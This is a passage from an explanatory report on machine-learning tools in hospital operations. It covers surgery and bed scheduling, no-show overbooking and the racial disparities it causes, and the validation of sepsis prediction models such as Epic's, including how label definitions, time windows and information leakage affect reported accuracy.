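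A hospital should store the forecast and the reserved time as separate fields so that a reviewer can tell a poor model from a deliberate choice to book tightly. Schedulers also need to see both, because someone who mistakes a 133-minute booking for the model's best guess may add another ten minutes for safety.

### Starting or cancelling the last operation

The same formula can determine whether the day's last patient has surgery. In *Integrated Framework for Long-term Elective Surgery Management under Uncertainty*, da Silva, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) developed a version for a large public hospital in Campinas, Brazil. The time left in the session must at least equal the booking percentile for that type of operation. If less time remains, staff cancel the operation and end the session.

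In the invented Tuesday from the opening section, the third patient could enter the room at 15:35, 85 minutes before the staff were due to go home. If that patient's 120-minute operation has a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the rule requires 133 minutes at a ratio of two. The rule would cancel the operation at any ratio above about one seventh.

The cost formula for deciding whether to cancel an operation counts only unused and overtime minutes, so cancelling a patient adds nothing to it. Raising the overtime penalty to protect tired staff therefore leads to more cancellations. Da Silva and colleagues limit cancellations at the planning stage, by capping how many operations go into each session. A hospital that copied the cancellation rule without this cap would lack that protection. The coordinator on the day may also know that a patient has already been cancelled twice, and the hospital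 should either include this in the rule or let the coordinator override it.

### Building a whole schedule

Assigning patients to rooms and days is harder than booking one case, because every choice affects the others. In the predict-then-optimise approach, a model first predicts the length of each operation, and an optimisation program then searches for the assignment with the lowest total penalty. Every schedule must also meet constraints, such as never placing a surgeon in two rooms at once.

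Lex, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Predict-Then-Optimize Elective Orthopedic Surgery Scheduling*, tested this approach for hip and knee replacements. They trained their models on about 500,000 operations and simulated two years of weekly schedules for a Canadian hospital with 5 operating rooms and 11 surgeons. They penalized each minute of overtime twice as much as an unused minute. Compared with schedules based on the average length of each type of operation, the model-based schedules had 300 to 500 fewer minutes of overtime a week (12 to 20 per room per day) but more unused time.

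The size of the improvement depends on how overtime and unused time are weighted. In one setting, with a four-week pool of patients and times rounded up to 15 minutes, the model's schedule reduced overtime from 1,527 to 1,026 minutes a week but increased unused time from 149 to 264. The total penalty fell by 28% when overtime counted double and by 15% when unused time counted double. The result is more convincing because the model's schedule was better under both weightings.

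Giving the optimiser more freedom made the schedules worse. One version let surgeons operate in any room at any time. In theory, its best schedule should be at least as good as one with tighter limits, but in that same setting it had 1,451 minutes of overtime, compared with 1,026 when each surgeon kept one room for the day. Lex and colleagues think this happened because a late surgeon also delayed patients in a second room. The optimiser treated the predictions as exact, so it did not account for the risk of tight handovers. A reviewer can check how many rooms one overrun would disturb.

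One remedy is to give the optimiser a measure of how reliable each prediction is. *Improving ASP-based ORS Schedules through Machine Learning Predictions* (Bruno, Dodaro and colleagues, 2025) did this with data from three hospitals in Liguria, Italy, by sorting predicted surgery lengths into four levels of confidence. The scheduler that received these levels used the rooms better and overfilled them less often than a version based on averages. It uses answer set programming, in which developers write the requirements as logical statements and a solver looks for a schedule that satisfies them. One statement keeps a room almost free for emergencies, and another requires the schedule to include every patient in the top priority level. A surgeon or manager can check and dispute such statements much more easily than priorities that exist only as numerical weights.

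Reinforcement learning trains a program to schedule directly, without a separate optimisation step. The program makes decisions in a simulated hospital, receives rewards or penalties for the results, and gradually favours decisions that lead to higher rewards. The simulation generates arrivals, overruns and cancellations at random, so the program can practise on thousands of days without affecting anyone. The rewards and penalties represent the hospital's priorities. If the penalty for a cancellation is smaller than the penalty for an hour of overtime, the program will learn to cancel to avoid the overtime.

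Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, describe a simulation by Çalışkan and colleagues in which reinforcement learning reduced total delay by 43%, overtime by 46% and same-day cancellations by 55%. But the simulated hospital was simplified, and the program was tested only on the kinds of disruption its designers had thought to include. Haimovich and Fazel found no study of such a system in live use and advise against putting these figures in a business case.

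Scheduling software already used in hospitals can be much simpler. *Development and clinical application of an Intelligent Operating Room Scheduling System* describes a rule-based system in live use that assigns operating rooms and matches nurses to their subspecialties. The system reduced the time staff spent making the schedule. This benefit is more modest than those predicted in simulations, but the hospital measured it in practice.

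### Recovery and ward beds

A schedule that fills the operating rooms perfectly can still fail if no beds are free for patients after surgery. Lex and colleagues simulated a hospital with no limit on recovery beds, ward beds or staff. They considered this reasonable for their specialised centre, but in many hospitals beds are the tightest limit.

The number of beds a surgical programme needs is roughly the number of patients admitted per day multiplied by their average stay in days. If it admits six patients a day and they stay three days on average, it needs 18 beds. If the average stay is really three and a half days, it needs 21, so a half-day error that looks minor in a validation table would leave three patients without a bed.

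Karmel Shehadeh, who led a study of surgery planning with limited intensive care and ward beds, says in *Harnessing Data to End Hospital Gridlock and Streamline Surgery* (Harrison, 2025) that when intensive care is congested, the hospital must either discharge someone too early or cancel an operation. Her team's models plan rooms and beds together to find schedules that work across a range of possible operation lengths and recovery times. The estimated savings in operating costs are 24% to 60%, but no hospital has yet achieved them in practice. In the models, scheduling more operations can also overload the recovery units and cause more disruption, so a target based only on the number of operations would push a scheduler towards that overload.

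Hospitals can also deal with prediction errors after they appear. In *Prediction accuracy versus rescheduling flexibility in elective surgery management*, Smet, Doneda and colleagues (2025) studied how much accuracy matters when staff can revise the plan each weekday. They used records from Belgium's largest university hospital to create artificial predictions, adding random errors to each patient's true length of stay. This let them set the accuracy at any level without training a model. Planners in the simulation could postpone admissions, admit patients to a different suitable ward, transfer patients between wards, or do all three.

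Using all three worked best, and postponement alone worked worst. Flexibility could substitute for accuracy to a surprising extent. As predictions became less accurate, the harm increased at first and then levelled off. For bed occupancy, reducing the standard deviation of the errors made little difference unless it fell below three days. A hospital whose predictions are typically off by four days might therefore gain more from agreeing which wards can take each other's patients than from buying a somewhat better model.

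Flexibility has drawbacks, and the simulation left some of them out. The combined policy changed more patients' plans than any other, and nurses who are used to one type of surgery may work less efficiently with patients recovering from another. Smet and colleagues gave a ward change, a transfer and a postponement the same weight, although a patient with cancer would probably not consider them equally serious.

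Underestimating how long patients would stay shortened the waiting list but led to more cancellations, while overestimating had the reverse effect. A manager judged on the length of the waiting list would therefore have reason to prefer a model that underestimates stays, even though it causes more cancellations.

### Forecasting how many beds will be free

Bed managers have to combine several forecasts to estimate how many beds will be free tomorrow. They add expected discharges to the beds free now, then subtract expected emergency and planned admissions. A hospital with 12 free beds that expects 20 discharges, 18 emergency admissions and 10 planned ones should have 4 beds to spare. But if the forecasts of discharges and emergencies each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 4, the estimate of spare beds has a standard deviation of about 5.7, and there is roughly a 24% chance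 of running out. Timing matters too. If surgical patients need beds at noon but the discharged patients leave at 17:00, patients can wait five hours even when there are enough beds for the day as a whole.

Length-of-stay models feed the discharge forecast. To forecast emergency admissions, a model can estimate each person's chance of admission from the emergency department, and the software adds up the chances. If three patients have chances of 90%, 50% and 20%, an average of 1.6 will need a bed, but the manager has to reserve a whole number of beds. One bed has a 45% chance of being enough, and two have a 91% chance. If leaving a patient without a bed is four times as bad as leaving a bed empty, the booking formula gives the 80th percentile, so the manager should hold two beds.

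*Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* (King, Farrington and colleagues, 2022) describes a live system at University College London Hospitals that forecasts the number of emergency admissions within a set number of hours. It uses current patient records and allows for people who have not yet arrived. When tested on past visits, its forecasts had a mean absolute error of 4.0 admissions, compared with 6.5 for a simpler benchmark. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the model's error rose only to 4.2, but the benchmark's fell to 4.9. A hospital that tracked only the model's error would not have noticed that the model had lost most of its advantage over the benchmark.

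A forecast that is off by four admissions may be good enough for a large hospital but useless for a single ward. A forecast of total admissions also does not show whether the patients will need a side room, a heart monitor or a bed on a women's ward. A bed manager can correct for things missing from the data, such as a ward closed by an infection, but probably only an audit would show that a forecast is three beds too low every Monday.

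### Missed appointments and overbooking

A clinic that double-books has to decide which slots to share. Suppose the patient already in a slot has a chance q of not coming. A second patient helps if the first stays away, because the slot would otherwise be empty, and causes a wait if both come. Whether the second patient turns up affects both outcomes equally, so it cancels out. Double-booking is worthwhile when:

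q > cost of a clash ÷ (cost of a clash + cost of an empty slot)

Under the same booking formula, if a clash is half as bad as an empty slot, the clinic should double-book when the risk of absence exceeds one third. The threshold rises to one half if the two are equally bad. Because the rule compares a probability with a fixed threshold, it works only if the predictions are well calibrated.

Predictions appear to make overbooking more efficient. *Decision analysis framework for predicting no-shows to appointments using machine learning algorithms* cites a comparison by Huang and Hanauer in which using predictions reduced patients' waiting by at least 6%, staff overtime by 27% and total costs by 3%. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which predictions mainly shortened waits where the risk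 of absence was low and mainly reduced idle time where it was high. It also describes simulations in which prediction-based rules did better than overbooking every session by the same percentage.

### Who does the waiting

The savings come from scheduling the patients least likely to attend close together, and attendance rates differ between groups of patients. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) studied a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments than other patients. The data covered about 40,000 appointments at a clinic on the US East Coast, according to a news report carried by Patsnap Synapse. State-of-the-art scheduling methods put the patients most likely to miss appointments in overbooked slots or the slots right after them, where waits are longest. In the resulting schedules, Black patients waited about 30% longer than others.

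An invented clinic shows how this happens. It has eight patients and six 20-minute slots, three in the morning and three in the afternoon. Four patients belong to group A, whose members attend 90% of the time, and four to group B, whose members attend 60% of the time. Two slots must therefore take two patients each. The clinic double-books the last slot of the morning and the last of the afternoon so that nobody else is delayed if both patients come. When both do come, one of them, chosen at random, waits 20 minutes.

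If the clinic puts all four group B patients in the shared slots, both patients in a slot come 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Pairing group A patients instead would raise that to 81%.

| Patients in the shared slots | Total expected wait (minutes) | Expected empty slots | Average wait, group A attenders (minutes) | Average wait, group B attenders (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B only | 14.4 | 0.72 | 0 | 6 |
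| One from each group | 21.6 | 1.08 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Group A only | 32.4 | 1.62 | 9 | 0 |

An optimiser that minimises waiting and empty slots will choose the first row because it has the least of both. The waiting falls on the group B patients who came. Even a group B patient who has never missed an appointment is scheduled the same way if the model relies on characteristics the group shares. No prediction in this example is wrong, so checking the model's accuracy or calibration would not reveal a problem, and someone has to compare waiting times by group.

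Samorani and colleagues proposed a "race-aware" objective, which minimises the waiting time of whichever racial group would wait longest, instead of the waiting time of all patients. Of the three rows in the table, the mixed slots best meet this objective. If the toy clinic also saw the group B patient first in three out of five clashes, patients who attended would wait an average of 3.6 minutes in both groups. In the real clinic's data, the objective eliminated the disparity at a cost similar to the standard method's. Fairness raises the cost more in the toy clinic, probably because there are so few ways to arrange its patients.

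Samorani and colleagues also tried methods that did not use race, but none was both efficient and fair. Patsnap Synapse reports that removing socioeconomic factors from the data did not end the disparity either. Other inputs, such as past absences, can carry much of the same information. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* argues for treating prediction and optimisation as separate steps. The fix that worked supports this, because it changed the optimisation step and left the predictions alone.

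Another possible rule is to promise every patient a maximum wait. *Robust Appointment Scheduling with Waiting Time Guarantees* (2024) develops schedules that do this, with limits based on how long people say they are willing to wait. This protects individuals from very long waits, and the clinic needs no data on race to do it. But the guarantee would not have helped group B. Nobody in the invented clinic waits more than 20 minutes, so a 20-minute guarantee would allow the first row of the table.

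These results come from schedules computed for one clinic's data. The INFORMS press release *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021) overstates them by describing 30% longer waits as a general finding about healthcare. There might be no gap at a clinic where attendance is similar across groups, and a wider one where attendance differs more or the clinic overbooks more.

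### Using the same score to help people attend

A clinic can phone patients who are likely to miss an appointment, or offer them a lift, instead of double-booking them. Phoning a reliable patient by mistake wastes a few minutes of staff time, whereas double-booking one may leave them sitting in a crowded waiting room. Reminders can therefore rely on a less accurate model than double-booking can. Patients with the highest predicted risk also get the most help instead of the longest waits.

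Reminder calls take staff time, and Laverty and colleagues' English pilot showed that many of them are never made. Suppose a clinic phones 100 patients who each have a 40% chance of missing their visit, and the calls prevent a quarter of the absences. At three minutes a call, the clinic spends five hours to save ten appointments. That is worthwhile for hour-long appointments with a specialist, but not for ten-minute blood tests.

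Clinics should be careful about combining phone calls with double-booking. If the calls raise attendance in group B from 60% to 70%, the chance that two group B patients sharing a slot both turn up rises from 36% to 49%. A scheduler working from the old scores would not expect the extra clashes.

Help with transport addresses a cause of missed visits that a phone call can't. Shannon Harris, one of Samorani's co-authors, says in the INFORMS release that Black patients sometimes miss visits because of transport problems and are then given overbooked slots. *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging*, which used the records of 42,795 patients at SickKids Hospital in Toronto, linked family income and the number of caregivers to both missed visits and waits of over an hour. The families who have the most trouble getting to appointments may also wait the longest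 when they arrive.

Free transport doesn't always reduce missed appointments, though. In *Association of Rideshare-Based Transportation Services and Missed Primary Care Appointments*, Chaiyachati, Hubbard and colleagues (2018) offered free rides to Philadelphia patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. Patients offered rides missed 36.5% of their appointments, compared with 36.7% for patients who got no offer. The researchers did not select patients by predicted risk or by whether they lacked transport, so a better-aimed offer might do more.

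A no-show score estimates how likely a patient is to miss an appointment but not why, so it gives staff little help in choosing what support to offer. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* reports that a model for children's appointments, intended for double-booking, did well even for video visits, with an AUROC of 0.90. Its developers take this as a sign of "innate factors" separate from transport. That seems too strong, since a parent who can't leave work or has a poor internet connection will miss video visits too. Staff would do better to ask the patient what the difficulty is before choosing between a reminder, a lift and an evening appointment.

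### Allocating care by predicted cost

The best-known case of unfair allocation by a health algorithm involved a model that predicted its target well. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra support, such as nursing help and appointments. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration. The tool did not use race as an input.

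The developers had trained the model to predict how much each patient's care would cost, assuming that sicker people cost more. But Black patients had cost about $1,800 less per year to treat than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. The model learned this pattern and gave Black patients lower scores. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing patients by sickness would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

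Doctors could review the candidates before enrolment, but their decisions corrected only a small part of the bias, as one would expect from the information they had. A doctor looking at a high-scoring patient sees someone who really is ill and has no reason to object. A sicker patient with a lower score is not on the automatic list.

The researchers then worked with the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients. Training the model to predict a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the tool, and asked the company either to show that the tool did not discriminate or to stop using it.

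Hospital scheduling has similar problems, because the data record the care people received. A model of clinic demand trained on past bookings will predict low demand in a district where people could not get appointments, and a hospital that follows it will again offer them few appointments. Smet and colleagues note that length of stay depends partly on whether a patient has family or social care to go home to. A scheduler that favours short predicted stays may therefore put people who live alone at the back of the queue, even if their surgery is urgent. The person approving a model should ask what it predicts and which patients have a low predicted value for reasons other than low need.

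Returning these decisions to staff would not make them fair either. *Rationing by Race* (2022) analysed 107,000 admissions to a large US health system and found that deaths in hospital rose among Black patients, but not among White patients, as hospitals filled up. Singh and Venkataramani attribute this to people rationing scarce care by race. To judge whether an allocation tool is unfair, a hospital should therefore compare the tool's results by group with those of the staff decisions it would replace.

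## Building and validating a model that predicts patient deterioration

Patient deterioration, unlike the end of an operation, has no single recorded time against which to check a prediction. The team building a model therefore has to decide what counts as deterioration, how early a warning should come, how often to score each patient, and whether to measure accuracy per score or per hospital stay. The same model can look excellent or barely better than guessing depending on these decisions.

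### Which event counts

Developers of general deterioration models often predict death or a transfer from a ward to intensive care, because the EHR records both. But a transfer depends on a decision as well as on the patient's condition. If intensive care is full, a very ill patient may stay on the ward and recover there. The data will then show no deterioration, and an alert about that patient would count as false. A reviewer can find such cases by reading the notes for a sample of the alerts counted as false.

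Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is harder to define because no single test confirms it. Researchers use different rules to infer it from test results, vital signs and treatment orders. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial that measured one model's accuracy under three definitions, using 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group. Sepsis-3 is the most widely used definition in research. US hospitals use SEP-1 for quality reporting, and public health officials designed the Adult Sepsis Event to track how common sepsis is.

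| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value at a balanced threshold | Median warning (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 |

A supplier could quote an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.85 for the same model on the same patients, depending on the definition of sepsis. The AUROC was highest for SEP-1, but fewer patients met that definition, so a larger share of the alerts were false than under Sepsis-3.

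A definition of sepsis also sets the time of onset, and clinicians may want to act well before then. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read case histories drawn from eight real patients. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. The Mass General Brigham model's median warning was 3.4 hours, so an alert that counts as early in a validation study could arrive after many clinicians would have begun treatment. The real gap may be smaller, because sepsis is probably easier to recognise in a written case than on a busy ward.

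Definitions that depend on treatment also leave out patients whom nobody treated. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, acknowledge that their version of Sepsis-3 covers only patients who had cultures and antibiotics. If staff missed a case, the patient would be recorded as not having sepsis, and a correct alert would be counted as a false alarm. Reviewing the records of patients who died unexpectedly would reveal some of these cases.

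### How far ahead to predict

With a longer prediction window, more alerts are correct because more events fall inside it, but staff learn less from each alert about when to act. Wong and colleagues tested the current version of a sepsis model from Epic, the medical-record company, at four US health systems. Only 2% to 4% of the scores above the alert threshold were followed by the start of sepsis within 4 hours. The share was 3% to 5% within 12 hours and 13% to 26% over the rest of the stay.

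By contrast, the AUROC at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta fell as the prediction window lengthened, from 0.86 for the 4-hour window to 0.76 for the rest of the stay. A vendor could advertise the AUROC from a short window alongside the positive predictive value from a long one, so buyers should ask for both measures over the same window.

Some studies test a model only on its scores from a fixed time before onset, such as six hours. Ward staff don't know when that moment has arrived, so a fairer test uses every score from the whole stay. *A methodological systematic review of validation and performance of sepsis real-time prediction* reports a median AUROC of 0.886 for scores six hours before onset, but 0.783 when researchers tested models on external data across the full stay. The review also used a utility score, which rewards timely alerts, penalises late or false ones, and gives zero to a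 tool that never raises an alert. The median utility score fell from 0.381 in internal tests to −0.164 in external ones.

Averages across studies are a poor guide to how far ahead a model should predict. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found a higher pooled AUROC for models that predicted sepsis more than 4 hours ahead (0.926) than for those with shorter windows (0.894). Predicting further ahead is unlikely to be easier. The two groups of studies defined their prediction windows differently, and the ranges of plausible values for their AUROCs overlapped.

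### Counting by score or by stay

Epic's current sepsis model scores each patient every 15 minutes. Frequent scoring can catch a change sooner, but it also gives the model more chances to raise a false alarm. Specificity is the share of cases without the event that a model leaves unflagged. In Wong and colleagues' 4-hour test, specificity per score was 96% at both the University of Michigan and MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland. But the median Michigan patient had 93 scores, compared with 11 at MetroHealth. Measured over whole stays, specificity was 83% at Michigan and still 96% at MetroHealth.

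A hypothetical example shows how the two ways of counting differ. A patient stays three days and gets 288 scores. On the first day, pain after surgery raises the score above the threshold for two hours, which produces eight high scores. On the third day, the patient develops sepsis, and the four scores in the hour before onset are high. The model succeeds when measured per stay, but only 4 of its 12 high scores are correct when measured per score with an 8-hour window.

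*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Epic's current sepsis model per stay and per score, using 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUROC was 0.86 per stay but 0.62 per score, and the number of false alerts for every true one was 6 per stay but 24 per score.

The per-stay method overstates the model's performance in two ways. For patients who developed sepsis, it used the highest score in the 8 hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis had little time to trigger a false alarm, because their median stay was under 5 hours, compared with nearly 7 days for patients with sepsis.

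Tuttle and colleagues calculated per-score accuracy separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged the results, so their figure excludes any accuracy the model gained from the fact that most sepsis appears soon after arrival. This may partly explain why it is lower than Wong and colleagues' per-score results, which ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 for a 12-hour window. The Boston hospitals also used the model without adjusting it to their own patients.

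The per-stay figure is more relevant if a high score puts a patient on a watch list once, but if every high score interrupts a nurse, the per-score figure is closer to the nurse's experience.

Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for a few hours, and Wong and colleagues recommend doing so to reduce the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an 8-hour mute, the per-score AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing. They think early false alarms silenced the later alerts that mattered. For example, a false alarm ten hours before sepsis would block any new warning until the last two hours. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore test the model with muting on, because that is how its staff will use it.

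Hospitals can also compare models at an alert rate their staff can manage. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* (2020) fixed the number of alerts per hour and counted how many sepsis cases per day each model found early. A manager can use this result to decide how many nurses to assign to the alerts.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and converts the total into a risk score. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

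In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts on 18% of all stays.

Part of the gap came from definitions. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the federal public health agency. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. In his view, Epic had built a model to predict when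 clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic called the researchers' set-up hypothetical and said hospitals needed to tune the model before using it. Epic also said the threshold was low, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to catch as many possible cases as it can, and that a higher one would give nurses and attending doctors fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of cases, and the AUROC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold.

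Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The Michigan researchers had presented the same number as a weakness, because it was only 7% of the patients with sepsis. The model flagged about 7,000 stays, so staff would have had to assess roughly 38 patients to find each of the 183. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long an assessment takes and how much patients benefit from earlier treatment.

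The model's accuracy also varied widely between hospitals, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 in a later study of nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. One possible reason is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

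### What the figures mean for 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients and 7% of them, or 70, develop sepsis. In the 2021 Michigan study, the model's sensitivity (the share of patients with sepsis whom it flagged) was 33%, and its specificity was 83%. Applied to these patients:

- true alerts = 70 × 0.33, or about 23
- missed cases = 70 − 23 = 47
- false alerts = 930 × 0.17, or about 158

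Staff would have to assess 181 patients to find 23 with sepsis, a positive predictive value of about 13%. False alerts outnumber true ones by about seven to one because far more patients don't have sepsis than do.

The share of false alerts rises as the event becomes rarer. If only 2% of patients developed sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 7 true alerts and 167 false ones, a positive predictive value of 4%. A hospital that adopts a threshold from a sicker population should therefore expect a larger share of its alerts to be false.

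Improving specificity usually reduces false alarms more than improving sensitivity does. With 7% of patients developing sepsis, doubling the sensitivity to 66% would raise the positive predictive value from 13% to about 23%. Raising the specificity to 96% instead would cut false alerts from 158 to 37 per 1,000 patients and raise the positive predictive value to about 38%, but the model would still miss 47 of the 70 patients with sepsis.

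The nurses who respond to the 181 alerts will soon notice that most are false. To count the 47 missed cases, someone has to find every patient who developed sepsis and check whether an alert came first.

### How clinicians' suspicions leak into the score

Sepsis models can have a subtler form of time leakage than models of surgery length. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order antibiotics, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood during severe illness. These orders often enter the record before the patient meets the definition of sepsis, so a model can learn to predict sepsis from them. The prediction may be accurate, but it only reflects what the doctor already suspects.

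*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) checked the first Epic model for this problem using 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan. In about 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The paper measured the model's accuracy three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time.

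| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first related test or treatment order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The sepsis model's predictions were no better than guessing before clinicians acted. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspects that some of the data reflect clinicians' own belief that a patient has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. The first model used antibiotics as an input.

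Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop, because models also have less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC also fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 before the first order. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.15, so a shortage of early data could account for more than half of that drop.

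Late alerts are another sign of the problem. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the first model's median warning time was zero minutes at two county emergency departments in Texas. A reviewer can ask a supplier for the three rows that Kamran and colleagues calculated, and should be wary if the supplier can provide only the first.

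Removing orders from the inputs may not be enough, because a worried nurse may also check vital signs more often. Models that use clinical notes could make the problem worse. Dutta and colleagues suggest that such models may predict sepsis better, partly because notes can mention a suspected infection. But a model that detects "possible sepsis" in a doctor's note is repeating the doctor's view, and a validation study would count that as a correct prediction.

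### The second version

Epic began developing a replacement in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and released it in 2022. The new version uses boosted trees, and its training labels come from the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

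Wong and colleagues' study is the largest test of the second version so far, covering 227,091 hospital and emergency visits. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients. The second version's AUROC per stay ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. This comparison is a better measure of the improvement than one with the 0.63 from 2021, which came from admitted patients only.

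To compare the sites, the researchers chose the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one. The threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts or miss far more cases than it expected. The positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%. The next table applies each site's published rates to 1,000 patients.

| Model and site | Patients with sepsis | True alerts | False alerts | Missed cases |
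|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, Michigan (2021 study) | 70 | 23 | 158 | 47 |
| Second version, Michigan | 41 | 25 | 163 | 16 |
| Second version, Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 38 | 112 | 26 |
| Second version, Emory | 35 | 21 | 58 | 14 |
| Second version, MetroHealth | 18 | 11 | 39 | 7 |

The study undercounts the second version's missed cases because it left out some of the patients whose sepsis appeared earliest. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count result yet, since those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they counted as missed, the model would have caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%. Staff need to know that the tool gives them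 no reliable warning for these patients.

The second version seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicion. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis, the AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found no drop under the Sepsis-3 definition when they used only scores from before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics.

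Using only scores from before a lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. But a measure of how often alerts are correct rose, which suggests that this test compared sicker patients with one another. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop came from leakage.

Live use could also have inflated Wong and colleagues' results. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which help the patient meet the definition of sepsis and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals switched models, so this effect was probably small. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores from staff.

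The mix of patients also affects the AUROC. About 68% of the visits in the Mass General Brigham trial were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, many of whom would have been easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. When the researchers grouped scores by location, using an 8-hour window, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital that plans to use the tool on its wards should ask for results from ward patients.

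### The 2026 review of Epic's tools

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's predictive tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model had a pooled AUROC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The no-show model had 0.62, compared with Epic's figure of 0.77, while the Epic Deterioration Index had 0.79, close to Epic's 0.80.

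TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports Epic's reply that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. The objection is fair for sepsis, since all three studies behind the 0.65 tested the first version, and two came from the University of Michigan. The review is still relevant to the many organisations that had not switched to the newer version. Epic also said that the main finding, that hospitals should test and adapt the models locally, matches its own guidance to customers. That advice is hard to follow for a hospital without the staff to do this. Patel and colleagues note that Epic recommends at least 35,000 visits for adapting the newer sepsis model, which may rule out some small hospitals.

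### Comparing deterioration scores

Hospitals choosing a score need to compare scores on the same patients, because differences between hospitals can be larger than differences between models. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, a Yale study, makes this comparison for six scores that predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The researchers aligned the scores in time and repeatedly picked one moment at random from each stay, so patients with long stays did not dominate the results.

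| Score | Type | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | Boosted trees | 0.895 |
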